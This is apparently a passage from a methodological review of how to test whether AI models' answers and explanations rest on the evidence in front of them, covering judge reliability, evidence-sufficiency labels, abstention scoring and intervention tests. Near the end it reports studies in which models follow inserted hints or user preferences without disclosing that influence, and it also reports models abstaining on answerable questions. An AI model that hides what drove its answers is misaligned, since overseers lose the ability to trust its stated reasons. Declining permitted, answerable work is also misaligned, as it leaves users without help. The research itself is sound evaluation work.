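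The pass mark of 7 makes this worse. A clip needs at least three of its five trait ratings right to pass on ratings. If its explanation score is the average over the five traits, a GPT-5.5 clip with exactly three right has an expected score of about 5.09 + 0.6 × 2.78 = 6.8, just below the mark, and one with four right has an expected score of 7.3. By the earlier estimate that treats the traits as independent, more than half of the GPT-5.5 clips that pass on ratings have exactly three right. Many "confabulations" may therefore be clips on which the judge marked down the two wrong ratings, while the reasons for the three right ones were good.

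By the same arithmetic, a clip with only two right traits has an expected score of about 6.2, so few clips will fall in the joint cell for a failed rating and a passing explanation. That cell could in principle identify models whose explanations use the cues well but whose ratings differ from the crowd's, but a judge that is given the crowd's answer will rarely place a clip there.

### Agreement between judges

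Kang and colleagues repeated the grading on a random sample of 200 clips with two other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their rankings of the 27 models had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 with GPT-4o-mini's, and the top three stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ordering doesn't depend on one company's judge. The agreement can't show that the judges assess reasoning, because all three received the same prompt, which included the correct level. The models' scores also range from 1.94 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Video to 6.65 for the leaders, so even rough judges would agree on much of the order.

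GPT-4o-mini favours its own family by only about 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.25 for itself, too little to matter much in a table where the gaps between families are larger. It scored GPT-4o 0.97 points higher than the average of the other two judges, and itself 1.10 higher. But across all models, its scores averaged about 0.7 points higher than Haiku's and 1.0 higher than Flash-Lite's, so a gap of roughly 0.85 would be expected for any model.

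The judge's general leniency matters more because the pass mark is fixed. GPT-4o-mini was the most generous of the three judges, although Kang and colleagues take the fact that it almost never gives a 10 for coherence as confirmation that it doesn't inflate scores. None of these checks compares the judge's grades with a person's.

### Right verdicts with the wrong error

A judge can also be right for the wrong reason. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in answers to 2,092 questions from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a flawed answer to set against the correct one. There were four kinds of flaw, each used for 523 questions: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim, or a missing condition, such as the patients for whom a treatment is unsafe.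 Seven judges picked the better answer and gave a short rationale.

Li and colleagues sampled 100 rationales from each judge, all accompanying right verdicts. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether each rationale identified the planted error. It accepted 622 of the 700 (88.9%), so in about one in nine of the sampled verdicts, the judge chose the better answer without identifying what was wrong with the other.

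The acceptance rate was lower on 245 hard questions that at least one judge had got wrong, ranging from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are too uncertain to rank the judges by. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, and the published values and intervals fit samples of only four to 13 rationales per judge. GPT-4o-mini's 75.0% is also misleading by itself, because the rate covers only right verdicts and GPT-4o-mini gave few of them. It gave a right verdict with a supporting rationale on an estimated 20.3% of all the hard questions, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

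GPT-4o-mini was also the weakest of the seven judges on the full set, with 71% of verdicts right. On pairs where one answer contained an invented fact, it chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. MM-OCEAN gives GPT-4o-mini an easier job, since it can compare an explanation with a list of checked observations, but this is still a poor record for a judge that has to spot invented cues.

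When the flawed answer left out a condition, GPT-4o-mini unexpectedly outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the full set, choosing correctly on 95% of pairs compared with 86%. Length may explain this. Deleting a condition tends to shorten the flawed answer, so a judge that prefers longer answers would choose correctly without noticing the omission. Two other results fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues padded the flawed answers to about twice their length, GPT-4o-mini was right on both the plain and the padded version only 51.0% of the time. On a separate set of 139 hard pairs, in which the flawed answer also gained one or two true statements, its score for missing conditions fell to 51.7%, about chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 36.7%, though only 30 of these pairs concerned missing conditions.

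How often a judge catches planted errors also depends on which model wrote them. For 200 of the questions, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the flawed answers instead of GPT-4o. The judges' accuracy on invented facts dropped by 22 to 40 points, although GPT-4o rated the flaws in the two sets as almost equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same. A planted-error test can therefore help to choose a judge, but it can't measure how often that judge will miss the errors that models make on their own.

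### Models that grade their own bad reasons

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write the bad reasons themselves. In their "right for wrong reason" test, a model must answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation is wrong. In a separate query, the same model judges whether the answer is right and the reasoning incorrect or misleading. The score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

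The models averaged 0.58, which means they recognised their own bad explanations as bad about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the models were told to give an incomplete explanation rather than a wrong one, the average fell to −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

GPT-5's score doesn't show that it can't recognise bad reasoning, because it may have either accepted a faulty explanation or written a sound one despite the instruction and then judged it correctly. The test compares a model only with itself, and nobody checked independently that the explanations were wrong. The same doubt applies to the incomplete explanations. In the example prompt, the model reasons that 11 must be the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3, which is enough to choose between those four numbers.

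High scores are ambiguous too. The consistent reply in this test is always "yes", so a model that agreed with everything would score 1.00. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency to agree from real consistency. Also asking the "wrong reasoning" question about correct explanations would expose it, because a model that recognises bad reasoning should answer "no" for those.

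### Safeguards for a reasoning score

Withholding the answer key from the judge would only partly fix the overlap in MM-OCEAN. If the judge received the checked observations without the crowd's level, its score would at least not contain the rating by construction, but a judge that can solve the problem could still work out the answer itself. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* isolates this difficulty with mathematical solutions that reach a valid answer through invalid steps. A judge that solves the problem and checks whether the answers match will pass all of them. Evaluators who want to grade the reasoning should therefore withhold the solution's final answer as well as the key, and include some such solutions to test whether the judge still catches the flaw.

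Telling the judge what to look for also helps, though the evidence is indirect. In Li and colleagues' study, the checking model was given both answers and the type of planted error, and had to reject rationales that offered only general praise or named a different error. One person reviewed 120 of its decisions and agreed with 110. In all ten disagreements, the model had rejected a rationale that the person accepted, and six of the ten concerned missing conditions. Li and colleagues don't compare this prompt with a vaguer one on the same rationales, so it's unclear how much the specific instructions contributed to the agreement. The method also requires knowing the error beforehand, which limits it to planted errors or tasks with a detailed reference.

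The human review covered all 78 rejections and 42 of the 622 acceptances. It found ten mistaken rejections, and correcting them lowers the share of right verdicts without the right reason from 11.1% to 9.7%. It found no errors among the 42 acceptances, but the error rate across all acceptances could still be as high as about 7%, which would raise the share to roughly 16%. The reviewer could also see the model's labels, which probably increased the agreement. A blind review of more acceptances would narrow the range with little extra work.

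Comparing judges from several model families can expose a bias, but it can't show which judge is right. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o review the same 120 rationales. Of the 26 that Claude models wrote, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 50%, GPT-4o 69% and the human reviewer 73%. The usual worry is that a judge will favor its own family, but here the Claude judge was harsher on its own family than GPT-4o was. Only the human labels showed that it was too harsh.

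Having a model check its own reasoning has the least support. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency across their twelve tests with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for medical exam scores. The comparison covered ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The results give no reason to trust a model's approval of its own reasoning, though they don't show that consistency causes errors.

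## Checking whether the input contained the evidence

On some benchmark items, the model could not have found the facts that a fact-by-fact audit checks, because whoever set the label had information the model was not given. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an interview about possible depression in which nobody talks about sleep. The label is "no sleep disturbance", and a model predicts the same. The label may well be correct, since it comes from a clinical scale, but no model could ground that answer in the transcript.

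EviDial, the benchmark they built to count such answers, covers 382 conversations from three collections. PDCH has 99 psychiatric interviews with 72 patients at a Chinese hospital. E-DAIC has 271 English interviews by Ellie, a virtual interviewer. According to *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models*, either a hidden person or an AI system controls Ellie. The main analysis leaves out TalkDep, which has 12 scripted conversations with invented patients. The other two collections have 343 participants, each labeled for eight symptoms, which makes 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. A symptom counts as present if its score on the scale is above zero.

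### Four states of evidence

Each pair gets one of four evidence states. Evidence is *absent* if the transcript has nothing usable on the symptom, *partial* if it has some indications but not enough, *conflicting* if it supports both answers, and *sufficient* if it supports exactly one. Four rules determine which statements are usable. The examples come from Xu and colleagues, except the one for scope.

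| Rule | Requirement | Example for sleep disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The statement is about the participant | "My mother can't sleep at all" doesn't count |
| Time | It falls within the period the scale covers | "I had terrible insomnia in college" doesn't count |
| Scope | It covers the relevant parts of the symptom | Falling asleep easily doesn't rule out waking at night |
| Withdrawal | The speaker doesn't take it back | "I haven't been sleeping well this week" stops counting after "Well, actually I meant last month" |

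A transcript with all these remarks about bad sleep would still have the state "absent". The scope rule also makes it harder to establish that a symptom is missing, because the participant has to deny every relevant part of it, whereas one qualifying complaint is enough to show that it is present.

Sufficient evidence can point to the wrong answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a text as sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question, without reference to an answer key. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but mentioning a train journey from Paris to Marseille would.

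### Two rates with different denominators

Let *N* be the number of predictions a model was supposed to make and *C* the number that match the label. Among the matches, *U* have absent, partial or conflicting evidence, and *D* have sufficient evidence for the opposite answer. EviDial's two main scores are then

unsupported-correct rate = (U + D) ÷ N

unsupported share of correct answers = (U + D) ÷ C

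Both leave out predictions whose evidence state is unresolved, but there were none in the model tests.

The first score, the unsupported-correct rate, improves when a model answers less often, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score of zero. When Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite directly about 87 pairs, it got 52 right, 43 of them without support. The unsupported-correct rate was 49.4% and the unsupported share was 82.7%. When they told it to abstain whenever the transcript was insufficient, it answered 30 pairs and got 26 right, 18 of them without support. The unsupported-correct rate fell to 20.7%, but the unsupported share fell only to 69.2%, and the number of supported right answers went from nine to eight.

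### What the interviews contain

EviDial's reference labels classify 82.8% of the 2,744 pairs as lacking sufficient evidence, with evidence absent for 42.6% and partial for 40.2%. Evidence is sufficient for 74.1% of pairs in the PDCH collection and 1.9% in the E-DAIC collection. E-DAIC supplies 79% of the pairs, so the overall figure mostly reflects that collection. If the two collections had equal weight, about 62% of pairs would lack sufficient evidence.

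Some of the difference probably comes from the interviews. PDCH's are diagnostic and have a median of 276 speaker turns, compared with 60 in E-DAIC. E-DAIC's labels come from the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire, so the interview doesn't have to cover every symptom on it. Ishikawa and Duke (2026) also point out in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* that E-DAIC's own transcripts contain only the participant's side. They transcribed the audio again to recover the questions, without which an answer such as "not really" means little. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reformat the transcripts, and nobody has independently checked that this preserved their clinical meaning. The collections differ in language, scale and preparation, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

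### What the right answers rest on

Xu and colleagues tested three small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-plus, once each on the 87 pairs. When asked directly, each model got 52 right. All three were right on 42 pairs, but only eight of these had sufficient evidence for the predicted label. Another 28 had partial evidence or none, and six had sufficient evidence for the opposite answer. Depending on the model and prompt, 69.2% to 96.9% of right answers were unsupported.

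These shares are a weaker measure of the models than they seem. Wherever the reference marks a pair's evidence as sufficient, that evidence supports the presence of a symptom, never its absence, so a correct "no symptom" answer always counts as unsupported. The published rates imply that about 56% of all pairs have a positive label. A program that always answered "present" would be right on those pairs, and 76% of its right answers would be unsupported. A program that flipped a coin would have an unsupported share of about 87%. The three models' shares under direct questioning, 81% to 83%, lie between the two. The 87 pairs may have a different mix of labels, but most of the unsupported share clearly comes from the data.

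Xu and colleagues also note that the shares for different models and prompts fall on both sides of 82.8%, the proportion of all pairs without sufficient evidence. They would expect this if the models differed mainly in which pairs they answered, not in how they used evidence.

Requiring quotations did not help either. In one set of prompts, the model had to quote a decisive statement by the patient and check that statement's subject, time and scope before answering. The table gives counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

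| Model and prompt | Answered | Right | Right and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, direct | 82 | 52 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, quotation required | 78 | 56 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, abstain if insufficient | 30 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, direct | 83 | 52 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini, quotation required | 71 | 52 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini, abstain if insufficient | 59 | 45 | 10 |

A prompt can't add evidence to a transcript, so the number of supported right answers hardly changed. Models can also misjudge whether their evidence is sufficient. A fourth prompt required the evidence, its state and the answer together, with instructions to abstain unless the evidence was sufficient. Gemini abstained on only one of 87 pairs. It got only 32 right, and 31 of those were unsupported.

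Xu and colleagues caution that an unsupported right answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so they don't claim that the model ignored the evidence or relied on what is common among patients. A model might, for instance, reasonably infer poor sleep from a patient's exhaustion and low mood, which EviDial's rules don't count as sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly from insufficient text. Some of those were yes-or-no questions with a 50% chance of success, and in others the text supplied a clue that the model could combine with what it already knew. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), which tests the diagnosis of financial problems, reports 254 cases in which models succeeded without retrieving all the required evidence. Its results don't show whether the models used shortcuts or the list of required evidence was too strict.

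### How far to trust the reference

The evidence states come mainly from three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cast 5,240 valid votes, fewer than two per pair. Gemini judged none of the pairs from PDCH, the Chinese interviews, and Claude judged fewer than half, so Qwen cast the only vote on more than half of them. PDCH supplies about nine in ten of the pairs with sufficient evidence. The gap between PDCH and E-DAIC may therefore partly reflect which judges voted on each collection.

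Xu and colleagues combined the votes using random-effects latent class analysis. This method treats the true state of each pair as unknown and estimates how often each judge reports each state for a given true state. It also allows for the possibility that all the judges lean the same way on some pairs. It then selects the most probable state for each pair. A plurality vote gives a state for only 77.3% of pairs, and the two methods differ on 13.3% of the pairs where both give one. The plurality vote finds six pairs with sufficient evidence that a symptom is absent, while latent class analysis finds none, so the complete lack of such pairs depends partly on the method.

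Agreement among judges can't validate the reference, because they may share the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues examined this on an earlier panel of five judging procedures, which agreed unanimously on 73.1% of 5,283 pairs. They summarised the correlations between the votes in a *participation ratio*. If all *k* judges correlate equally, at *r*, it is

participation ratio = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r²)

The ratio was 1.40, from which they conclude that five judges contribute roughly as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Their appendix undercuts this conclusion. Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and each judge errs on 5% of them independently of the others. Their votes correlate at 0.81 because all five are usually correct, and the ratio is 1.38. A ratio of 1.40 could therefore come from judges whose errors are independent.

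Measuring shared mistakes requires an outside standard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine language models with the majority view of 100 people on how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The formula resembles the participation ratio but uses the average correlation between the judges' errors, *φ*, instead of the correlation between their votes:

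effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With *φ* at 0.391, the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. By this measure, the five judges in Xu and colleagues' appendix would count as five effective votes. EviDial's judges may well share mistakes as Kohli's did, but the 1.40 doesn't measure how many.

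Xu and colleagues also tested the three current judges on transcripts edited so that their evidence state was known. Some edits removed the evidence, and others added a denial or a remark about another person. No judge reached the 85% pass mark on any of the six types of failure, and the best result was 20 out of 61. Technical faults caused some early failures, but accuracy stayed below 85% after repairs. People identified the intended state in 80–92% of cases, so the task was possible.

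A judge can fail a test without being misled by the edit. Several tests left good evidence in place and added a distraction. A judge that rated the original evidence insufficient would fail these tests even if the distraction had no effect. The judges may be stricter than people, in which case the reference would understate how much evidence the transcripts contain.

The strongest support for the reference comes from a blinded human study in which two annotators independently labelled 120 pairs and a third person resolved their disagreements. The judges' combined votes matched the human labels on 76.5% of pairs. Xu and colleagues then rescored the model answers that overlapped with this sample. On average, 79.1% of right answers were unsupported according to the human labels, compared with 81.8% according to the judges' labels, and no combination of model and prompt changed by more than 4.9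 points. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the judges' mistakes. But the annotators applied the same rules as the judges, so the study can't test whether those rules are too strict.

### Missing evidence in other benchmarks

The same defect can occur whenever a person labels an item from a full record and the model sees only part of it. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found it in his own benchmark of 470 questions about venture-financing documents. A person read each whole document to set the answer, but the model received only an excerpt. An automatic check for the passage supporting each answer flagged 36 items. In 17 of these, the evidence was missing from the excerpt. In another 17, the excerpt contained the necessary numbers, but the model had to calculate the answer from them because no passage stated it. In the last two, the excerpt was adequate, but Alam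 couldn't trace the label to its source.

Alam expected missing evidence to make answers unstable. He asked each question 20 times, and a model's answers varied on 33.8% of the items without evidence and 8.7% of those not flagged as missing evidence. But when he restored the evidence on ten items, the rate of instability fell by only 5.8 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Harder questions among the items without evidence may explain much of the original difference.

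Missing evidence can also make models look worse than they are. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) audited 135 questions about financial regulation for which a search system had found apparently relevant passages. In 35 cases, the passages lacked some or all of the facts in the answer key. Two models both failed on 16 questions. On 13 of these, they had reported the passages faithfully, but the passages didn't contain the expected answer. Memory made models look better on nine questions, where at least one model was right although the passages lacked the answer.

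On the 98 questions with full evidence, eleven models each got between 95 and 98 right. On 56 questions for which the search found nothing, their accuracy ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. The near-perfect scores may be partly an artefact of the audit. The language-model agents that assessed the evidence could see some models' answers and whether these had been marked correct, so they may have been more likely to call the evidence incomplete on questions that models had failed. No human expert has checked their labels.

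### Abstaining as a correct response

A model without sufficient evidence should be able to say so without losing to one that guesses. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering pays on average when *p* exceeds

(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) ÷ (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

Ordinary accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that deducts one point for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining, which raises this threshold to 0.5. Deducting three points would raise it to 0.75.

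A lucky answer can still escape such a penalty. In tests on medical notes with the evidence removed, *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) therefore reports both the share of inputs that the system answers and the share that it answers wrongly. A system that answered all of 100 such inputs and got 60 right would score 100% on the first rate but 40% on the second, which leaves out the 60 right answers given without evidence.

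*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks what dose to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Those models are now old, and many newer ones do better. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests agents on satellite images, includes 12 questions for which "insufficient evidence" is the right answer. Each model attempted each question three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of their 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

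Some newer models abstain when they could have answered. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs on EarthRecord's answerable recognition questions, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) finds a similar problem in agents that must decide whether an action is allowed. Even when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could look up the missing facts, it held back in 30.8% of cases where the action was allowed.

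## Changing the evidence and watching the answer

A model's answer may not depend on the evidence in the input, even when that evidence is sufficient and the model can point to it. Scores on unedited items can't show whether it does, because the evidence is always present. The evaluator has to remove the evidence, replace it or add to it, then rerun the item with everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

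Suppose a benchmark shows a photo of a street and asks whether it is raining. The right answer is yes, and the only sign of rain is a row of open umbrellas. Three models answer yes, cite the umbrellas in their explanations and find them when asked, so all three pass every component. The evaluator then removes the umbrellas in one edit, which makes the right answer no, and changes the colour of a coat in another, which should not affect the answer.

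| | Original photo | Umbrellas removed | Coat recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | yes | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | no | yes |
| Model D | yes | yes | yes |
| Model E | yes | no | no |

Model D says yes to every question about rain, perhaps because the answer is usually yes. Its explanation is accurate about the photo, but the umbrellas play no part in its answer. The usual measure of this is

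effect of the cue = P(original answer, intact input) − P(original answer, input without the cue)

The effect is 0 for D and 1 for both C and E. Recolouring the coat distinguishes C from E, because E changes its answer after any edit. An effect therefore means little without a comparison edit that should not change the answer, like the sham edits in Luo and colleagues' logic puzzles.

### Hiding the deciding paragraph

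*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed evidence inside the model without changing the text. The questions in its benchmark, HopToM, are about nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. One paragraph of each story describes the event that decides the answer. Language models draw on earlier words through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became.

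They give the drop in *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm:

drop in nats = ln(probability before ÷ probability after)

A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72. The table shows the average drop for correct answers by two open models.

| Hidden paragraph | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Decides the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Decides only a shorter question | 0.5 | 0.2 |
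| Chosen at random | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A drop of 16.7 nats divides the probability by about 18 million, and a drop of 12.1 nats divides it by about 180,000. Hiding random paragraphs lowers the probability by only 6% and 2%, so the correct answers depended on the right paragraph.

The same method helps explain the errors. On questions with four nested beliefs, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were right answers to a shorter question, one that stops earlier in the chain, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. You et al. examined 214 such errors from Gemma and 187 from Qwen. Hiding the paragraph needed for the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's errors and 90% of Qwen's. Hiding the paragraph needed for the full question made almost no difference (0.01 nats for Gemma and 0.13 for Qwen).

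The test shows which paragraph an answer depends on, but not why the model used that paragraph. In many of HopToM's questions, the deepest belief goes back to one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that simply names an early location can be right. Hiding the early paragraph would make that answer less probable too.

You and colleagues therefore also sorted the questions by whether a simpler rule gives the right answer, such as naming the object's real location or the last-named person's own belief. On questions with at least two nested beliefs, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen got 56% when a simpler rule worked, but both got 10% when none did. The two groups contain different questions, so this comparison isn't an intervention, and some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. But the errors also suggest that the models often answered a simpler question than the one asked.

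### Replacing the right option

An evaluator can keep a multiple-choice question the same and change its options. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, and several scored below chance. Models trained for reasoning lost substantially less accuracy than the others.

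Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the replacement blocks recall and forces a model to eliminate every other option. A comparison of two question sets supports the claim about recall. The models scored slightly higher on a private set than on a public one, but the replacement lowered their scores more on the public set, as expected if they had memorised some of its answers.

Models that know something about the subject also contribute to the drop. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can see at once that it is missing from the list, but a person who would only recognise the name on seeing it has to rule out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth one by one. Recognition is a weaker form of knowledge, but it also works outside the benchmark.

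A third possible explanation is that models avoid "None of the other answers" because it is seldom right in ordinary tests. That could explain scores below chance, since a model that guessed among the options would score at chance. Evaluators could check by also adding the option to questions that keep their correct answer. If a model chose it equally rarely in both cases, the drop in its score would be weak evidence about recall.

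### Red herrings in an economics exam

Adding an irrelevant passage tests the opposite requirement, that the answer should stay the same. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems and a second version of each with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. The red herrings have a median length of 37 words, in problems of about 226 words. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

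Accuracy was 58.7% on the clean problems, and the red herring lowered it by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the loss from the red herring.

A model judge, Grok 4.3, also scored the explanations that Akimitsu had requested.

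| Score | Clean problem | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The answer and reasoning scores fell together, but the models' explanations still led to their answers. A judge that checked only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the decline. As in MM-OCEAN, however, the judge knew the right answer, so the two scores may partly measure the same thing.

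An average loss can also understate how much a red herring hurts a model on problems it can solve. If a model never solves the clean version of a problem, adding a red herring can't lower its score, and this was the case for 20.4% of the model-problem pairs that Akimitsu examined. Without those pairs, the average loss rises from 12.6 to 17.1 points. It reaches 21.4 points among pairs where the model got at least half of the clean attempts right.

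These larger figures probably overstate the effect, because Akimitsu chose the pairs using the same clean attempts that serve as the baseline. A model that was lucky on those attempts stays in the sample and then tends to do worse with or without the red herring. The excluded pairs show the same bias in reverse. Models never solved them in the clean attempts but solved about 5% of them with the red herring, by a rough calculation from the published estimates. Choosing the pairs on one set of clean attempts and measuring the loss against another would remove this bias.

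The design doesn't separate the effect of the red herring's content from the effect of its length either, because no version adds a neutral passage. Adding irrelevant text changed many answers, but the extra length may have caused some of those changes.

### Cues that should lead to different answers

The two versions in a *contrast pair* have different right answers, and a model must get both right, as with the twin sentences in the Winograd schemas. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to test whether models can tell sufficient evidence from evidence that is merely relevant. In one story, Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk and doesn't see a coworker swap the oat milk for almond milk. She should change her mind if she tastes the foam and finds it almond-like, but not if she only notices a nearby carton labelled "Almond Milk", because nothing connects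 the carton to the pitcher.

Chan and colleagues compared 18 models on 138 groups of cues. The cues in each group share the same story, prior belief, event and sense. The models answered that the belief changed for 83.3% of sufficient cues, 53.0% of relevant but insufficient ones and 29.4% of irrelevant ones. They distinguished the sufficient cue from the insufficient one in only 26.7% of pairs, and from the irrelevant one in 47.4%. When the models were prompted to think step by step, these two figures rose to 36.1% and 58.4%.

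The 26.7% is below the independence baseline of about 39% (0.833 × 0.470), the share of pairs that would be right if success on the two cues were unrelated. The score is lower mainly because the right answers are opposites, so a model that habitually answers "changed" gets one right and the other wrong. The scoring rule also counts ties as failures, and without them the figure is 32.5%. MM-OCEAN's joint rates hardly differed from the baseline, but here the joint score shows something not apparent from the separate scores, that a model can recognise 83% of sufficient cues largely because it says "changed" too readily.

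Some of that readiness to answer "changed" comes from how the question is asked. On a smaller set of 30 stories, four models answered "changed" for 41.7% of insufficient cues under the original wording. With neutral wording and a third option for when the information doesn't settle the matter, the rate fell to 27.5%. That was still 19.2 percentage points higher than the rate for irrelevant cues, so the models still had difficulty with plausible but weak evidence.

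The cues in a pair also differ in style. A simple classifier that saw only the cue's wording distinguished sufficient from insufficient cues with 67.8% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This doesn't prove that the models relied on style, because stronger evidence is naturally worded differently. When Chan and colleagues removed the story and the prior belief, MiniMax-M2.5's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 86% to 56%, slightly below the 58% or so it would get by always answering "no change". The model therefore could not have relied on the cue's wording alone.

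### Inserted hints and stated reasons

An evaluator can also add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows it and admits to doing so. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added lines such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to general-knowledge questions. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and used a model to judge whether the written reasoning described the hint's influence. Merely repeating the hint didn't count.

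DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Other hints produced lower rates. When a black square marked the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned following it 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model cited this reply as its reason for changing its answer.

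Some switches have nothing to do with the hint. Models changed their answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small differences in the prompt, and about 10–30% of the time when given a hint. At worst (5% against 10%), half of the switches would be accidental, and a model can't honestly attribute those to the hint. The real disclosure rates may therefore be somewhat higher, but accidental switches can't explain the difference between 59% and 7%.

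Newer models also vary in how much they disclose. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The information appeared either in the user's message or in tool output, such as email search results. It was either an explicit summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. One judge call received only the reasoning and another only the answer, so neither verdict could be influenced by the other part.

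When the models followed a preference, all 15 stated that decision less often if the information came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often if it was implicit rather than explicit. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A related gap concerned how often models followed a preference without stating the decision. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of the 15, but in four of those seven, this was mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

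However, this design is weaker than Chua and Evans's at showing that the added information changed the answer. On average, models took the user's side in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. The users' preferences are split equally between two sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would still agree with the user half the time. Gema and colleagues count only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, which helps, but any added text might prompt a model to take a position.

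Coincidental matches could also widen the gap between messages and tools. If a model ignores information from tools more often, more of its matches there are coincidences, and in those cases it has no decision to report. OLMo 3.1-32B, which has the largest gap, seldom followed preferences that came from tools. Giving a model the same scenario with opposite preferences and comparing its answers would show how many answers the information changed.

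Hint experiments show that a model's stated reason can leave out something that changed its answer. They don't show how often this happens on ordinary questions, where nobody has planted a misleading hint. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences.

### Redundant cues, unusual inputs and harder questions

An answer can depend on a piece of evidence and still not change when that evidence is edited. Suppose the rain photo shows a wet street as well as umbrellas. A model that uses both cues will still answer yes after either one is removed, so each cue will seem to have no effect. Its answers differ from Model D's only when the evaluator removes both. With *n* cues there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, so an evaluator can try only some of them for a video with a dozen observations.

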